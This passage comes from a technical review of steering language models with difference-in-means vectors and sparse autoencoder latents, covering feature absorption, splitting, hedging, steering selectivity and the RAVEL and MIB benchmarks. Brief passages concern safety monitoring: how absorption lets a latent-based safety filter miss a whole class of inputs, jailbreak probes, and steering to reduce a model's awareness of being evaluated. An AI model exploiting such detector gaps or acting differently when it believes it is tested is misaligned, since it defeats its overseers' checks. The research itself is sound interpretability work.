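The paper's main experiment compares steering with v and steering with v + w, where w is a random vector at right angles to v. Classifiers scored responses to 100 prompts for traits such as formality and politeness. The difference in scores averaged 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, below the usual threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. But w had length 1, while v kept its natural length, which the paper does not give. If v had length 10, adding w would turn it by less than six degrees and lengthen it by 0.5%.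 Two vectors that similar would appear equivalent in almost any experiment.

Some of Venkatesh and Kurapath's other results fit the conclusion less well. On prompts like those used to build the vector, the difference reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to noisy classifiers, but the difference is divided by the spread of the scores, so extra noise should normally make it smaller.

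They also compared each difference-in-means vector with the direction in which the activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two had a cosine similarity of −0.54 but produced similar scores. The comparison leaves out the unsteered model, so this could mean either that very different vectors can have the same effect or that neither vector had much effect.

Another test measures the logits directly and makes w as long as v. The table shows how far the logits moved in three of the ten combinations of model and trait.

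| Model and trait | Steering with v | Adding w to v | Replacing v with a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.73 | 40.93 | 57.78 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.06 | 118.24 | 165.91 |
| Llama, formality | 119.12 | 64.36 | 136.58 |

Adding w moved the logits between 54% and 105% as far as the original steering did, as the middle column shows. If w were in the null space, these values would be close to zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that adding w had less effect than replacing v with a random vector of the same length. This difference would be expected even if all directions mattered equally. Adding w changes the steering vector by the length of v, while the replacement changes it by about √2 times that length, so the ratio of the two effects would be about 0.71. In Qwen, it is between 0.67 and 0.73.

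The ratio is lower in Llama, probably because v affects the logits more than a random vector does, so removing v adds more to the last column. If the two effects are at right angles, the formality result should be √(119.12² + 64.36²), or about 135, close to the measured 137. So w seems to be an ordinary direction with an ordinary effect.

Two vectors can thus match on a trait score and still differ in their other effects, because a formality classifier reduces a whole answer to one number. The paper doesn't demonstrate this for any single pair of vectors, because the trait test and the logit test used perturbations of different lengths.

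### When the ambiguity matters for control

If two vectors had the same effect on every output, in every context and at every strength, an operator could safely use either, but would have no basis for calling one of them the model's own direction for formality. Venkatesh and Kurapath likewise describe the limitation as "representational, not functional". Control is at risk when vectors match only on the behaviours someone has measured, because they can still differ on others. Even two vectors with the same first-order effect can have different effects when the steering is stronger, or after fine-tuning has changed J.

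SAEs provide some direct evidence that control can work despite ambiguity. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of data. Under a matching rule like Paulo and Belrose's, only 2.2% of the latents in an SAE trained on 5 million tokens had a match in one trained on 500 million. But the two SAEs did about equally well in intervention tests. In one test, which checks whether an intervention changes a chosen attribute and preserves unrelated ones, the SAE trained on less data scored 0.555 and the other scored 0.573. In another, which removes latents to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, they scored 0.352 and 0.354.

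Neither dictionary scored close to a perfect 1, so the result doesn't show that both gave highly selective control. The dictionaries were also partly similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.45 between matched decoder directions. The test with the misleading cue removes up to 20 latents at once, and groups of latents may cover similar subspaces even when the individual latents differ. Steering with a single latent gives less protection against those individual differences.

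Better agreement between runs didn't bring better control in Nelson and colleagues' experiments. On Pythia-160M, the SAE that allows negative values had the most reproducible latents, but it did worse than the ordinary TopK SAE at removing a misleading cue (0.330 against 0.381). It also did worse on a test of whether removing latents for one class leaves other classes unaffected (0.031 against 0.043). The researchers suggest that the first test may favour TopK SAEs, because when latents can be negative, zero doesn't clearly mean that a concept is absent.

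Identification matters more when a conclusion depends on what the vector represents, as when Anthropic used steering to reduce Claude's evaluation awareness. Two vectors could reduce Claude's remarks about being tested by the same amount but lead to different conclusions about its safety if only one of them also weakened its ethical conduct.

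## How feature splitting and absorption affect interventions

Some of an SAE's faults come from its training objective, not from the random seed. The objective rewards using few latents, which can split one concept across several latents or keep a latent from activating on inputs where its concept is present. These faults make some interventions fail but have little effect on others.

### Why training leaves gaps

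Suppose a general concept p and a specific concept c have perpendicular directions of length 1, and p is present whenever c is. For example, p could be "starts with S" and c could be the word "short". In this simplified model, "short" produces the activation p + c, and other words beginning with S produce p.

A dictionary with a separate latent for each concept uses both to reconstruct p + c, giving a total of 1 + 1 = 2 under the usual sparsity penalty. A latent with the direction (p + c)/√2 can reconstruct it alone with an activation of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41. The general latent then has to stay off, which an encoder can achieve by computing p·h − c·h, since this gives 0 for "short" and 1 for the other S-words. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so minimising the penalty favours the one whose general latent stays off for "short", an effect called feature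 absorption. Limiting the number of active latents instead of penalising them also favours absorption, because merging two latents leaves room for another.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named the problem and proved that the sparsity loss falls steadily as the specific latent takes over more of p. The paper also produced absorption in toy data where p was present in 25% of inputs and c in 5%, always together with p. At those frequencies, the average penalty in the example is 0.30 with separate latents and 0.27 with absorption. The saving is small, but nothing in the loss offsets it. Absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy. When c appeared without p 5% of the time, the general latent still fired on p + c, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

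Feature splitting follows from the same incentive. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of punctuation. Because every punctuation mark is a comma, a full stop or some other particular mark, an SAE with enough latents can have one for each mark and none for punctuation in general. The general direction then remains only as a component of each specific latent. More data may not prevent splitting. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes toy data with two clusters, for which a large dictionary of random directions can reach a lower loss than the ideal dictionary of two latents, even with unlimited data.

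### What absorption does to an intervention

After absorption, the general latent writes p and the specific latent writes (p + c)/√2. The table shows how much of each concept remains in the activation for "short" after each intervention.

| Intervention | p | c |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Raise the specific latent by 1 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| Switch off the specific latent | 0 | 0 |
| Switch off the general latent | 1 | 1 |
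| Clamp the general latent to 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Remove the activation's component along p | 0 | 1 |

Raising the specific latent by one unit also adds about 0.71 of p, even if the operator wants only c. This may do little harm on an input that lacks both concepts, since c never occurs without p. Switching off the specific latent is worse because it removes the general concept along with the specific one.

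Switching off the general latent does nothing on "short", because the latent is already off there. Clamping fails for the same reason. It sets p to 2 on other S-words but to 3 on "short", where it adds the full amount to the p already present.

A safeguard that triggers only when the general latent fires would miss every absorbed input. For example, if a latent for weapons did not fire on one particular weapon, a filter based on it would block most requests about weapons but allow every request about that weapon.

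Directional ablation (the last row of the table) succeeds because absorption damages the general latent's encoder but leaves its decoder direction intact. The ablation measures p directly in the activation, so it works whether or not the latent fires. An operator could therefore use an SAE to find a direction and then ignore the SAE's activation values. In a real model, where directions overlap, ablating that direction would also remove a little of other concepts.

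### First letters in Gemma

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, using Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They had the model identify a word's first letter because the right answer is always known. Their prompts gave a few solved examples followed by an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:". They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the word, then compared the probes with the SAEs' latents.

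One latent seemed to stand for words starting with S. Its F1 score, which falls with both misses and false alarms, was 0.81. It didn't fire on "short", but a latent for that word did. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the S direction. Switching it off affected the model's spelling of "short" far more than switching off any other latent. This effect disappeared when the researchers removed the S component from the latent's direction before switching it off.

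A unit of the "short" latent adds only 0.12 of the general direction, compared with 0.71 in the worked example, so steering with it would mostly add "short". But the gap in the S latent is just as complete as in that example.

To count such cases, the researchers first accounted for splitting. They trained a k-sparse probe, a linear classifier that uses only k latents, and increased k one at a time. If an extra latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they treated the concept as split. The letter L, for instance, had one latent for the capital and another for the lower case. They then collected words for which all of a letter's latents were inactive but the ordinary probe identified the letter correctly. They counted a word as absorbed if one latent affected its spelling much more than any other and was at least slightly aligned with the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the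 number of absorbed words divided by the number that the ordinary probe classified correctly.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and the rate rose with both width and sparsity. A wider dictionary has room for more specific latents, and a sparser one gains more from merging features. They think their measure underestimates absorption because it excludes words on which the main latent fires weakly and words for which several latents absorb the feature together. But the measure covers only spelling, and a latent for deception could have more gaps or fewer.

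*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) extended the measure to these partial cases and applied it, with seven other tests, to more than 200 SAEs. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption worsened in every design, though only slightly in the Matryoshka SAE.

The absorption rate counts words, so it doesn't measure how much of its concept a latent has lost. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) define an absorbed fraction, the share of a general latent's average squared activation that a specific latent has taken over. In the toy data it is 0.05/0.25, or 20%, so switching off the general latent would miss a fifth of the concept. They prove that comparing two dictionaries recovers this fraction when each contains only those two latents, but in a full dictionary, other latents interfere with the comparison.

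### Hedging and the wrong sparsity

Absorption grows with dictionary width, but smaller dictionaries have a different fault. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few latents for all the concepts mixes correlated concepts into the latents it has, because this reduces reconstruction error.

With the same p and c at the same frequencies but only one latent, a latent that points along p reconstructs everything except c, and the average squared error is 0.05. The best single direction is proportional to p + 0.24c, which lowers the error to 0.038. The researchers' trained SAE also learned about a quarter as much of c as of p. If two concepts tend to exclude each other, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other.

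Hedging is worse than absorption for steering by adding a latent's direction. Absorption leaves the general latent's decoder direction clean, but hedging contaminates both the encoder and the decoder. Steering with a latent for feature p would then add some of feature c at any strength and on any input.

Researchers measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs and continuing the training. If an old latent had been representing part of a concept that a new latent takes over, the old latent's direction should shift. The shifts were largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer and shrank with width, but even with 65,536 latents they were larger than expected by chance. Changing the width therefore mostly replaces hedging with absorption, or the reverse.

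The number of latents an SAE can activate at once also affects whether it learns the right directions. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built toy data with 50 concepts, 11 of them present at a time on average. An SAE limited to five active latents learned mixed directions and had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while a dictionary with the true directions and the same limit had an error of 4.88. Researchers usually compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, and here they would have rejected the correct dictionary. Allowing too many active latents also caused mixing but left many latents correct, while allowing too few damaged all of them.

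The best number of active latents seemed to be around 200 for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, whereas many public SAEs have fewer than 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that having too few active latents explains some of the disappointing results of sparse steering. For example, a latent for French poetry might include a negative component of the Harry Potter direction, which may not mean anything to the model. They did not test this explanation with steering experiments. The best number also depends on the test. Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 active latents as a compromise between their tests, but results on two tests of whether an intervention leaves other concepts unchanged were better with more than 400.

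### Matryoshka SAEs

The best-tested remedy for absorption changes the loss. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries inside one another, and each has to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it. Apart from a small extra term that keeps latents in use, the loss is

Σₘ ‖h − ĥₘ‖²

where ĥₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents and the sum runs over the chosen sizes. Bussmann and colleagues used five sizes between 2,048 and 65,536.

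Suppose that the smallest dictionary contains the latent for p but not the one for c. On the input p + c, its squared error is 1 if the latent for p fires and 2 if it doesn't. A gap in that latent's firing therefore increases the error, which it didn't do in an ordinary SAE. The table compares a Matryoshka SAE with an ordinary one of the same size on Gemma-2-2B, both with an average of 40 active latents.

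| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

This is a large improvement with a small loss of accuracy, though training took about 50% longer. The Matryoshka SAEs were also better at removing one concept from a classifier's input without disturbing others. This test is closer to control than a spelling test is, but it still measures a classifier's answers, not the text a steered model writes.

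However, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found more hedging in Matryoshka SAEs, because the inner dictionaries are small. In the example, the smallest dictionary could reduce its error further by mixing some c into the latent for p. Changing the weights of the different dictionary sizes gave a better balance between hedging and absorption, but eliminated neither. Karvonen and colleagues also found that the Matryoshka design often lost its advantage with more than 200 active latents, the number that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results support. With that many active latents, ordinary SAEs have less absorption to correct.

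### Steering with several latents

Harm to steering has been measured most directly for splitting. In *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), researchers tried to make models less toxic by steering with SAE latents. The text scored 0.062 higher for toxicity on average with a 65,000-latent SAE than with a 16,000-latent one. The researchers attributed this to splitting and tried steering with the sum of all the toxicity latents' decoder directions. This cut the difference to 0.01, and the text stayed fluent.

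The worked example suggests why a sum helps. If a concept p has split into n latents with directions (p + cᵢ)/√2, where the specific parts cᵢ are at right angles to p and to one another, each latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with p. Summing all n raises the similarity to √(n/(n + 1)), because the shared part accumulates while the specific parts point in different directions. The similarity is 0.87 for three latents and 0.95 for ten.

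The toxicity result doesn't prove that this is what happened. The two SAEs may differ in ways other than splitting. A sum of several directions is also usually longer than one of them, so the steering may just have been stronger. And although a lower toxicity score shows that steering had the intended effect, it doesn't show that steering became more selective.

Existing methods rank latents by how differently they behave on examples with and without the target behaviour, then steer with the top ones. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) replaces some of these with lower-ranked latents whose directions are similar to those of the best, giving less weight to the less similar ones. The total number stays the same, so using more latents can't explain any gain. In tests of four ranking methods on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B, with three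 tasks for each model, the success rate rose in all 24 comparisons, but typically by only about one percentage point. The largest gain was in detoxifying Llama, from 80.8% to 85.3%.

Restoring similar latents helped less than would be expected if sparse steering were weak mainly because it missed pieces of split concepts. Adding more latents didn't reliably help either. As Liu and colleagues increased the number of latents from 100 to 1,500, success usually rose quickly and then levelled off or fell, and some random selections from the top 150 beat the top 100. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) also reports better results from a chosen set of latents than from methods that steer with large numbers of them. On Gemma-2-9B, the set beat each of its latents used alone.

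Steering several latents together can partly compensate for feature splitting if the latents are chosen well. But choosing them usually requires labelled examples, and those are enough to compute a difference-in-means vector instead. A sum of hundreds of latents is also hardly sparse, and it is harder for an operator to inspect than a single named latent.

None of these experiments isolates absorption. A cleaner test would be to steer with a general latent on two sets of inputs, those where it fires and those where a specific latent has absorbed it, and compare the target behaviour and side effects. Based on the example, adding a fixed amount of the general direction should work about equally well on both sets, while clamping should overshoot on the absorbed inputs.

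### Adding, removing and detecting

An operator can add a concept with one direction that contains enough of it, but has to find every latent that carries the concept to remove it. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the characters that chat models play, found that switching off a single latent rarely changed a behaviour it was known to be tied to. The study therefore tested latents by adding their directions, which made the behaviour appear even when several latents shared it. Karvonen and colleagues use the same reasoning in their removal tests, which set latents to zero because steering a few important latents can change behaviour even when the concept is spread over many others.

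Successfully steering a model with a latent is weak evidence that the latent contains the whole concept. For example, turning up a latent may produce flattery, but if other latents carry the rest of the concept, the model will continue to flatter users after that latent is turned off.

Removal can work when researchers find the right group of latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports an experiment on tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. Switching off nine selected latents cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%. Switching off nine others that were about as active left it at 93.6% on average.

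Larger groups of latents can also do damage that tests of single latents miss, so a group needs to be tested as a whole before it is removed. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered Qwen3-1.7B against three latents, labelled philosophy of mind, wonder, and the model's disclaimers about being an AI. Steering against any one of them left unrelated answers intact, but steering against all three at the same strength turned recipes and instructions for changing a tyre into sentences full of placeholders. A strict detector found such text in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers used random directions that distorted the activations equally. They subtracted a fixed amount of each direction, which can go well past removing a concept, so switching the latents off might do less harm.

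Detection is the most vulnerable to these faults. If a latent fails to fire, the safeguard isn't triggered, so a stronger intervention can't help. These gaps are hard to find by inspecting examples on which the latent does fire, since those all look right, and the inputs it misses may change with the random seed. Reading several latents together covers some of the gaps. A dense probe avoids them by reading the activation directly, which may be one reason Smith and colleagues' dense probe performed better on unfamiliar jailbreaks than their SAE probes did.

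## Do features that look separate have separate effects?

Even if an SAE avoids the faults described so far and each of its latents fires on only one concept, steering with one latent could still change other concepts, because what a latent responds to and what it causes are different properties. Bricken and colleagues required the two to agree in a good decomposition, and several groups have since tested whether they do in SAEs.

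### How separate the latents look

Mueller and colleagues ran the most direct test, using a grammar they wrote to generate English sentences with known values for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (science, news, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. They trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B for about 382,000 of these sentences. The grammar also let them control how often science and positive sentiment occurred together, to see whether the SAEs would confuse the two.

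The comparison covered ReLU SAEs (the ordinary kind, with a sparsity penalty), TopK SAEs, Sparse Shift Autoencoders (SSAEs), and SpADE, a design based on weaker assumptions about how concepts are arranged in activation space. It also included public SAEs trained on ordinary text and linear probes trained with the labels.

The researchers measured separation in two ways. One was the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), for which they matched each concept value to its most correlated latent and averaged the correlations, much as in the original tests of SSAEs.

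The other measure, DCI-ES, helps to explain why an MCC is low. It starts from classifiers that predict the concepts from the latents, and records how much each latent contributes to each prediction. If pᵢⱼ is the share of latent i's importance that goes to concept j, the latent's disentanglement is

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ

where the base of the logarithm is the number of concepts. With four concepts, a latent that helps to predict only one of them scores 1, a latent that helps equally with two scores 0.5, and a latent that helps equally with all four scores 0. Completeness applies the same formula to a concept's importance across latents, so it is 1 when a single latent does all the work and falls as the concept spreads over more of them. Informativeness is the accuracy of a classifier that reads all the latents. Explicitness is high when a very simple classifier is enough.

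The SAEs did well on everything except completeness. Most latents responded to one concept, and simple classifiers could recover every concept from the latents almost perfectly, but each concept was spread over many latents. Adding latents to a k-sparse probe usually stopped helping much after about ten, but with ReLU SAEs the probe was still improving at 50. The labelled probes had a higher MCC than any SAE until the correlation between science and positive sentiment reached about 0.9.

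Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who Guards the Guardians?* that MCC and DCI scores can be systematically too high or too low when the data or the encoder violates the scores' assumptions. Even a correct score measures only what the latents detect, so Mueller and colleagues then steered with the latents.

### What steering with them changes

For each concept value, Mueller and colleagues took the latent that correlated with it most strongly and clamped it to five times its highest activation in the training data. Probes on the model's last layer then measured how far the log-odds of each concept value had moved. The selectivity of a latent is

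|change in its target| / Σ |change in each value of the other concepts|

The table shows the mean over latents, with the best latent in brackets. The second column gives the correlation between science and positive sentiment in the SAE's training data.

| SAE | Correlation | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
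| TopK | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

A score of 1 means the effect on the target equals the sum of the side effects. A perfectly selective latent would have no side effects and an infinite score. Because the sum covers seven to nine other values, many small side effects can produce a low score. If steering moves positive sentiment by 1 and each of the eight values of the other concepts by 0.25, the score is 0.5, although the target moved four times as far as any other value. A shift from present to past tense also counts twice in the sum, once for each tense.

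Even so, the side effects are large. A score of 0.29 means that the eight other values moved by 0.43 on average for every 1 the target moved. A user who turned up positive sentiment with such a latent could easily also notice a change in tense or subject. The mean score is below 1 for every SAE, and the best latent scores above 1 in only two of the twelve cases. More correlated training data did not consistently reduce selectivity.

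A latent can detect only one concept but change two when steered, because its encoder can correct for an overlap between the concepts' directions that remains in its decoder direction. Suppose that the model stores positive sentiment along (1, 0) and science along (0.6, 0.8). An encoder that computes h₁ − 0.75h₂ outputs 1 for the sentiment direction and 0 for the science direction, so the latent fires only on sentiment. Steering adds the decoder direction, (1, 0). If a later layer measures science by taking the dot product with (0.6, 0.8), steering raises the result by 0.6. If the layer instead computes 1.25h₂, which is also 1 for the science direction but 0 for the sentiment direction, steering doesn't change the result. The MCC and DCI-ES depend only on the latents' activations, so they are the same in both cases.

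The SSAE results suggest that later layers do not fully explain side effects. Mueller and colleagues trained the SSAEs on the last layer, which the probes also read. Since no layers lie between the SSAEs and the probes, side effects there should come directly from overlap between the latents' decoder directions and the probes' weights.

The experiment was limited to two small models, four concepts and sentences from a grammar, which are much less varied than ordinary text. The researchers steered with one latent per concept, although they had just found that each concept was spread over about ten. The probes were accurate and specific on unsteered sentences, but steering at five times the highest activation may produce activations unlike any they were trained on. The selectivity test also left out difference-in-means vectors, so it can't show whether mixed vectors would have been worse. Still,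 the experiment shows that high disentanglement scores don't guarantee selective steering, even in a simple setting designed to make the concepts easy to separate.

### Side effects that add up

Mueller and colleagues also steered with two latents at once and compared the result with the sum of the effects of steering with each one separately. For positive sentiment and for science, the sum matched the measured changes almost exactly (R² of 0.98 to 1.00), even in SAEs trained on highly correlated data.

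An intervention can therefore be unselective but predictable. An operator who has measured what each latent does alone can calculate what a pair will do, without testing every pair. In principle, the operator could also use one latent to cancel another's side effect. Suppose a sentiment latent raises sentiment by 2 and science by 1, while a science latent raises sentiment by 0.4 and science by 2. Turning the first up by one unit and the second down by half a unit would raise sentiment by 1.8 and leave science unchanged. This is the response-matrix method with latents as the controls, and it works even though each latent affects both sentiment and science.

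Besides additivity, cancellation requires that halving or reversing a push halves or reverses its effect. The published test covers only positive strengths, from 0.1 to 5 times the latent's highest activation, and a high R² over such a wide range can hide large relative errors at the weaker strengths. The SSAE result is also nearly guaranteed, because the researchers steered and applied a linear probe at the last layer, where the contributions add. The ReLU and TopK results are more informative, because the researchers steered at the middle layer, with half the model between the steering and the probes.

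This kind of predictability also requires measuring each latent's effects first, so it doesn't meet Ong and colleagues' stricter standard. But it undermines one argument for disentangled features, that people can combine controls safely only if each control affects a single concept.

### Latents that detect and latents that produce

One reason steering works poorly may be that researchers choose the wrong latents. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish latents that mainly detect a pattern in the input from latents that mainly affect the output. They first use the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to a latent's decoder direction, to list the 20 tokens that the direction favours most. To get the input score, they take the tokens that most strongly activate the latent and calculate what share of them are on this list.

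To get the output score, they turn the latent up strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the highest-ranked token from the list. If that token has rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens and probability p, its value is

(1 − r/V) p

and the score is the increase in this value caused by steering. It is near 1 when the latent makes the model almost certain to produce one of its own words. Computing it takes a single run of the model and no labelled examples.

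They scored 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Latents in the first half of the layers typically had high input scores and output scores near zero. Latents in the last third showed the reverse, and those in between scored low on both. One latent in layer 8 fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Turning it up had no useful effect, and eventually the text broke down into repetitions of "school", as if the model were continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and turning it up produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

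A few latents scored high on both, but they often produced words associated with the ones they detect. For example, turning up a latent for "contact" made the model write about lenses.

AxBench scores steering towards a concept from 0 to 2. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. These are gains of 86% and 21% over Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered run. The two- to threefold improvement they describe is relative to the lower scores AxBench had published for SAEs. The test pairs each concept with one latent, so discarding a latent seems to remove its concept from the average, and the filter would not help an operator who needs that concept.

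The output score also ignores side effects, since it measures only whether a latent produces its own words. Mueller and colleagues tested whether choosing latents by their effect would make steering more selective by repeating their experiment with the latents that most influenced the probe's reading of the target, as estimated from gradients. These latents generally moved their targets much further but were slightly less selective. Choosing latents that produce a concept can fix steering that is too weak, but it didn't remove the side effects.

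Other studies confirm that how well a latent detects a concept is a poor guide to its effects. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents searched SAEs for latents that represent given concepts. Several agents found latents that separated examples with and without the concept almost perfectly, but very few of these latents steered reliably. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the coefficients used to select latents with the measured effect of slightly raising or lowering each one. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effects, and they had the opposite sign in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the model, where 50% is no better than chance.

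Part of the problem is that detection scores often ignore whether a latent points toward a feature or away from it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy model in which the latent matched to a known feature pointed in nearly the opposite direction. Matching by absolute similarity counts this as a success, but turning the latent up pushed the model away from the feature, and the measured effect was exactly zero.

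Removing a latent may also have different effects in different contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, the study that removed nine latents from a task, also removed individual latents from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in next-token scores. Few latents changed the scores in a consistent direction. The paper explains this by distinguishing latents tied to a fact from latents tied to an operation, such as copying an earlier word. Removing a copying latent lowers the score of whichever word the model was about to copy, so the effect depends on the prompt even though the latent's function stays the same. The latents tied to facts had more orderly effects, but these usually covered several directions too.

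### Whether interpretable SAEs steer better

People often choose an SAE because its latents are easy to describe. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. For the interpretability score, a language model described each latent from examples, then predicted which new texts would activate it. For the steering score, a judge rated the steered text on the presence of the concept, instruction following and fluency.

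The rank correlation between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.30, so the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among SAEs with about 50 active latents per token, and disappeared among those with 500 or more. Interpretability therefore helps somewhat when choosing between very sparse SAEs, but is of almost no use for denser ones.

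Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed how concentrated the model's next-token predictions were. This raised the average steering score on Gemma-2-2B from 0.13 to 0.33. Selecting latents by Arad and colleagues' output score gave 0.23. But Wang and colleagues tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the subset that steered best, so part of the gain may come from that choice.

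They also report that the link with interpretability vanishes after selection, with a correlation of −0.07. That correlation is with the percentage improvement in steering score, not with the final score. An SAE that already steered well has less room for a large percentage gain, so the result doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant among the best latents. Like the output score, their steering score doesn't measure changes in unrelated behaviours.

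### Changing one fact and keeping the others

A different test, *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), checks whether an intervention can change one attribute of a thing without changing the rest. The model reads a prompt such as "Paris is in the continent of", and the researchers replace part of its activation for Paris with the corresponding part of its activation for Tokyo. If that part encodes only the continent, the model should now answer "Asia". When the prompt asks what language people in Paris speak, the model should still answer "French" after the same replacement.

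The Cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes as intended, and the Iso score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. The final score is their average. Doing nothing would score about 50%, because no target attribute would change and all the others would stay the same. A final score near 50% is therefore a failure, whatever the separate Cause and Iso scores are.

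On Llama-2-7B, an SAE scored 49% on entities that were not in the training data. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses labelled examples to find a subspace whose replacement changes the target attribute, scored 57%. A version of DAS that also trained the subspace to leave other attributes unchanged scored 60% on unseen entities and 66% on new prompts about familiar ones. This favours separating effects, because penalising side effects directly made the intervention more selective. However, it was a weak test of SAEs, because Huang and colleagues trained theirs on only 100,000 sentences for each entity type, and its reconstruction errors could have damaged the answers.

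*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, repeats the city test using better public SAEs. The table gives each method's accuracy, in per cent, at its best layer. *MIB* uses the same procedure to choose which SAE latents and which single coordinates of the activation to replace.

| What is replaced | Gemma-2, continent | Gemma-2, country | Gemma-2, language | Llama-3.1, continent | Llama-3.1, country | Llama-3.1, language |
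|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace from DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Single coordinates | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| SAE latents | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Whole activation | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

The SAE latents did about as well as raw coordinates in two columns and worse in the other four. Researchers developed SAEs because individual coordinates mix concepts, so this result is a serious problem for the claim that SAEs provide better controls. DAS did best in all six columns, but it needs labelled examples of the intended effect.

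The SAE interventions in such tests don't have to be sparse either. Karvonen and colleagues include RAVEL in their benchmark and train a mask to choose which latents to transfer from one city to another. The study of concepts and functions used this procedure for a city's country, and the mask selected 12,900 of about 65,000 latents in a ReLU SAE and 2,828 in a TopK SAE of the same size. A good score therefore doesn't mean that an operator could change the country with one latent.

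*C²R* (2026) describes a training constraint that reduced feature splitting and absorption, but SAEs trained with it scored about the same on RAVEL as an ordinary SAE.

Small differences in scores on such tests need careful interpretation. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, evaluated the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The SAE's RAVEL score stayed close to 0.706, so the measurement is repeatable, though nobody can check it against a language model's true features. Two other intervention tests, the one with the misleading cue and the one that removes latents for a single class, did badly. In some settings, scores on both fell as SAEs received more training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better. Nelson and colleagues relied on both kinds of test, so their results on reproducibility and control are weaker evidence than they seemed.

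Huang and colleagues found that five supervised methods with different training objectives all had trouble separating a city's country from its language and its latitude from its longitude, although language and continent were separable. That all five had the same trouble suggests that the difficulty lies in how Llama-2-7B stores these facts, not in a poor choice of direction. It may also be reasonable for an intervention that makes the model place Paris in Japan to change the city's language to Japanese. Keeping the language as French would be more selective but would leave the model with a less coherent representation of the city.

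## Sparse and dense steering compared

People often steer a model toward a simpler goal than changing one fact about a city, such as getting coherent answers that bring in a certain topic. Several benchmarks test steering on this task, and some directly compare SAE latents with dense vectors.

### The AxBench comparison

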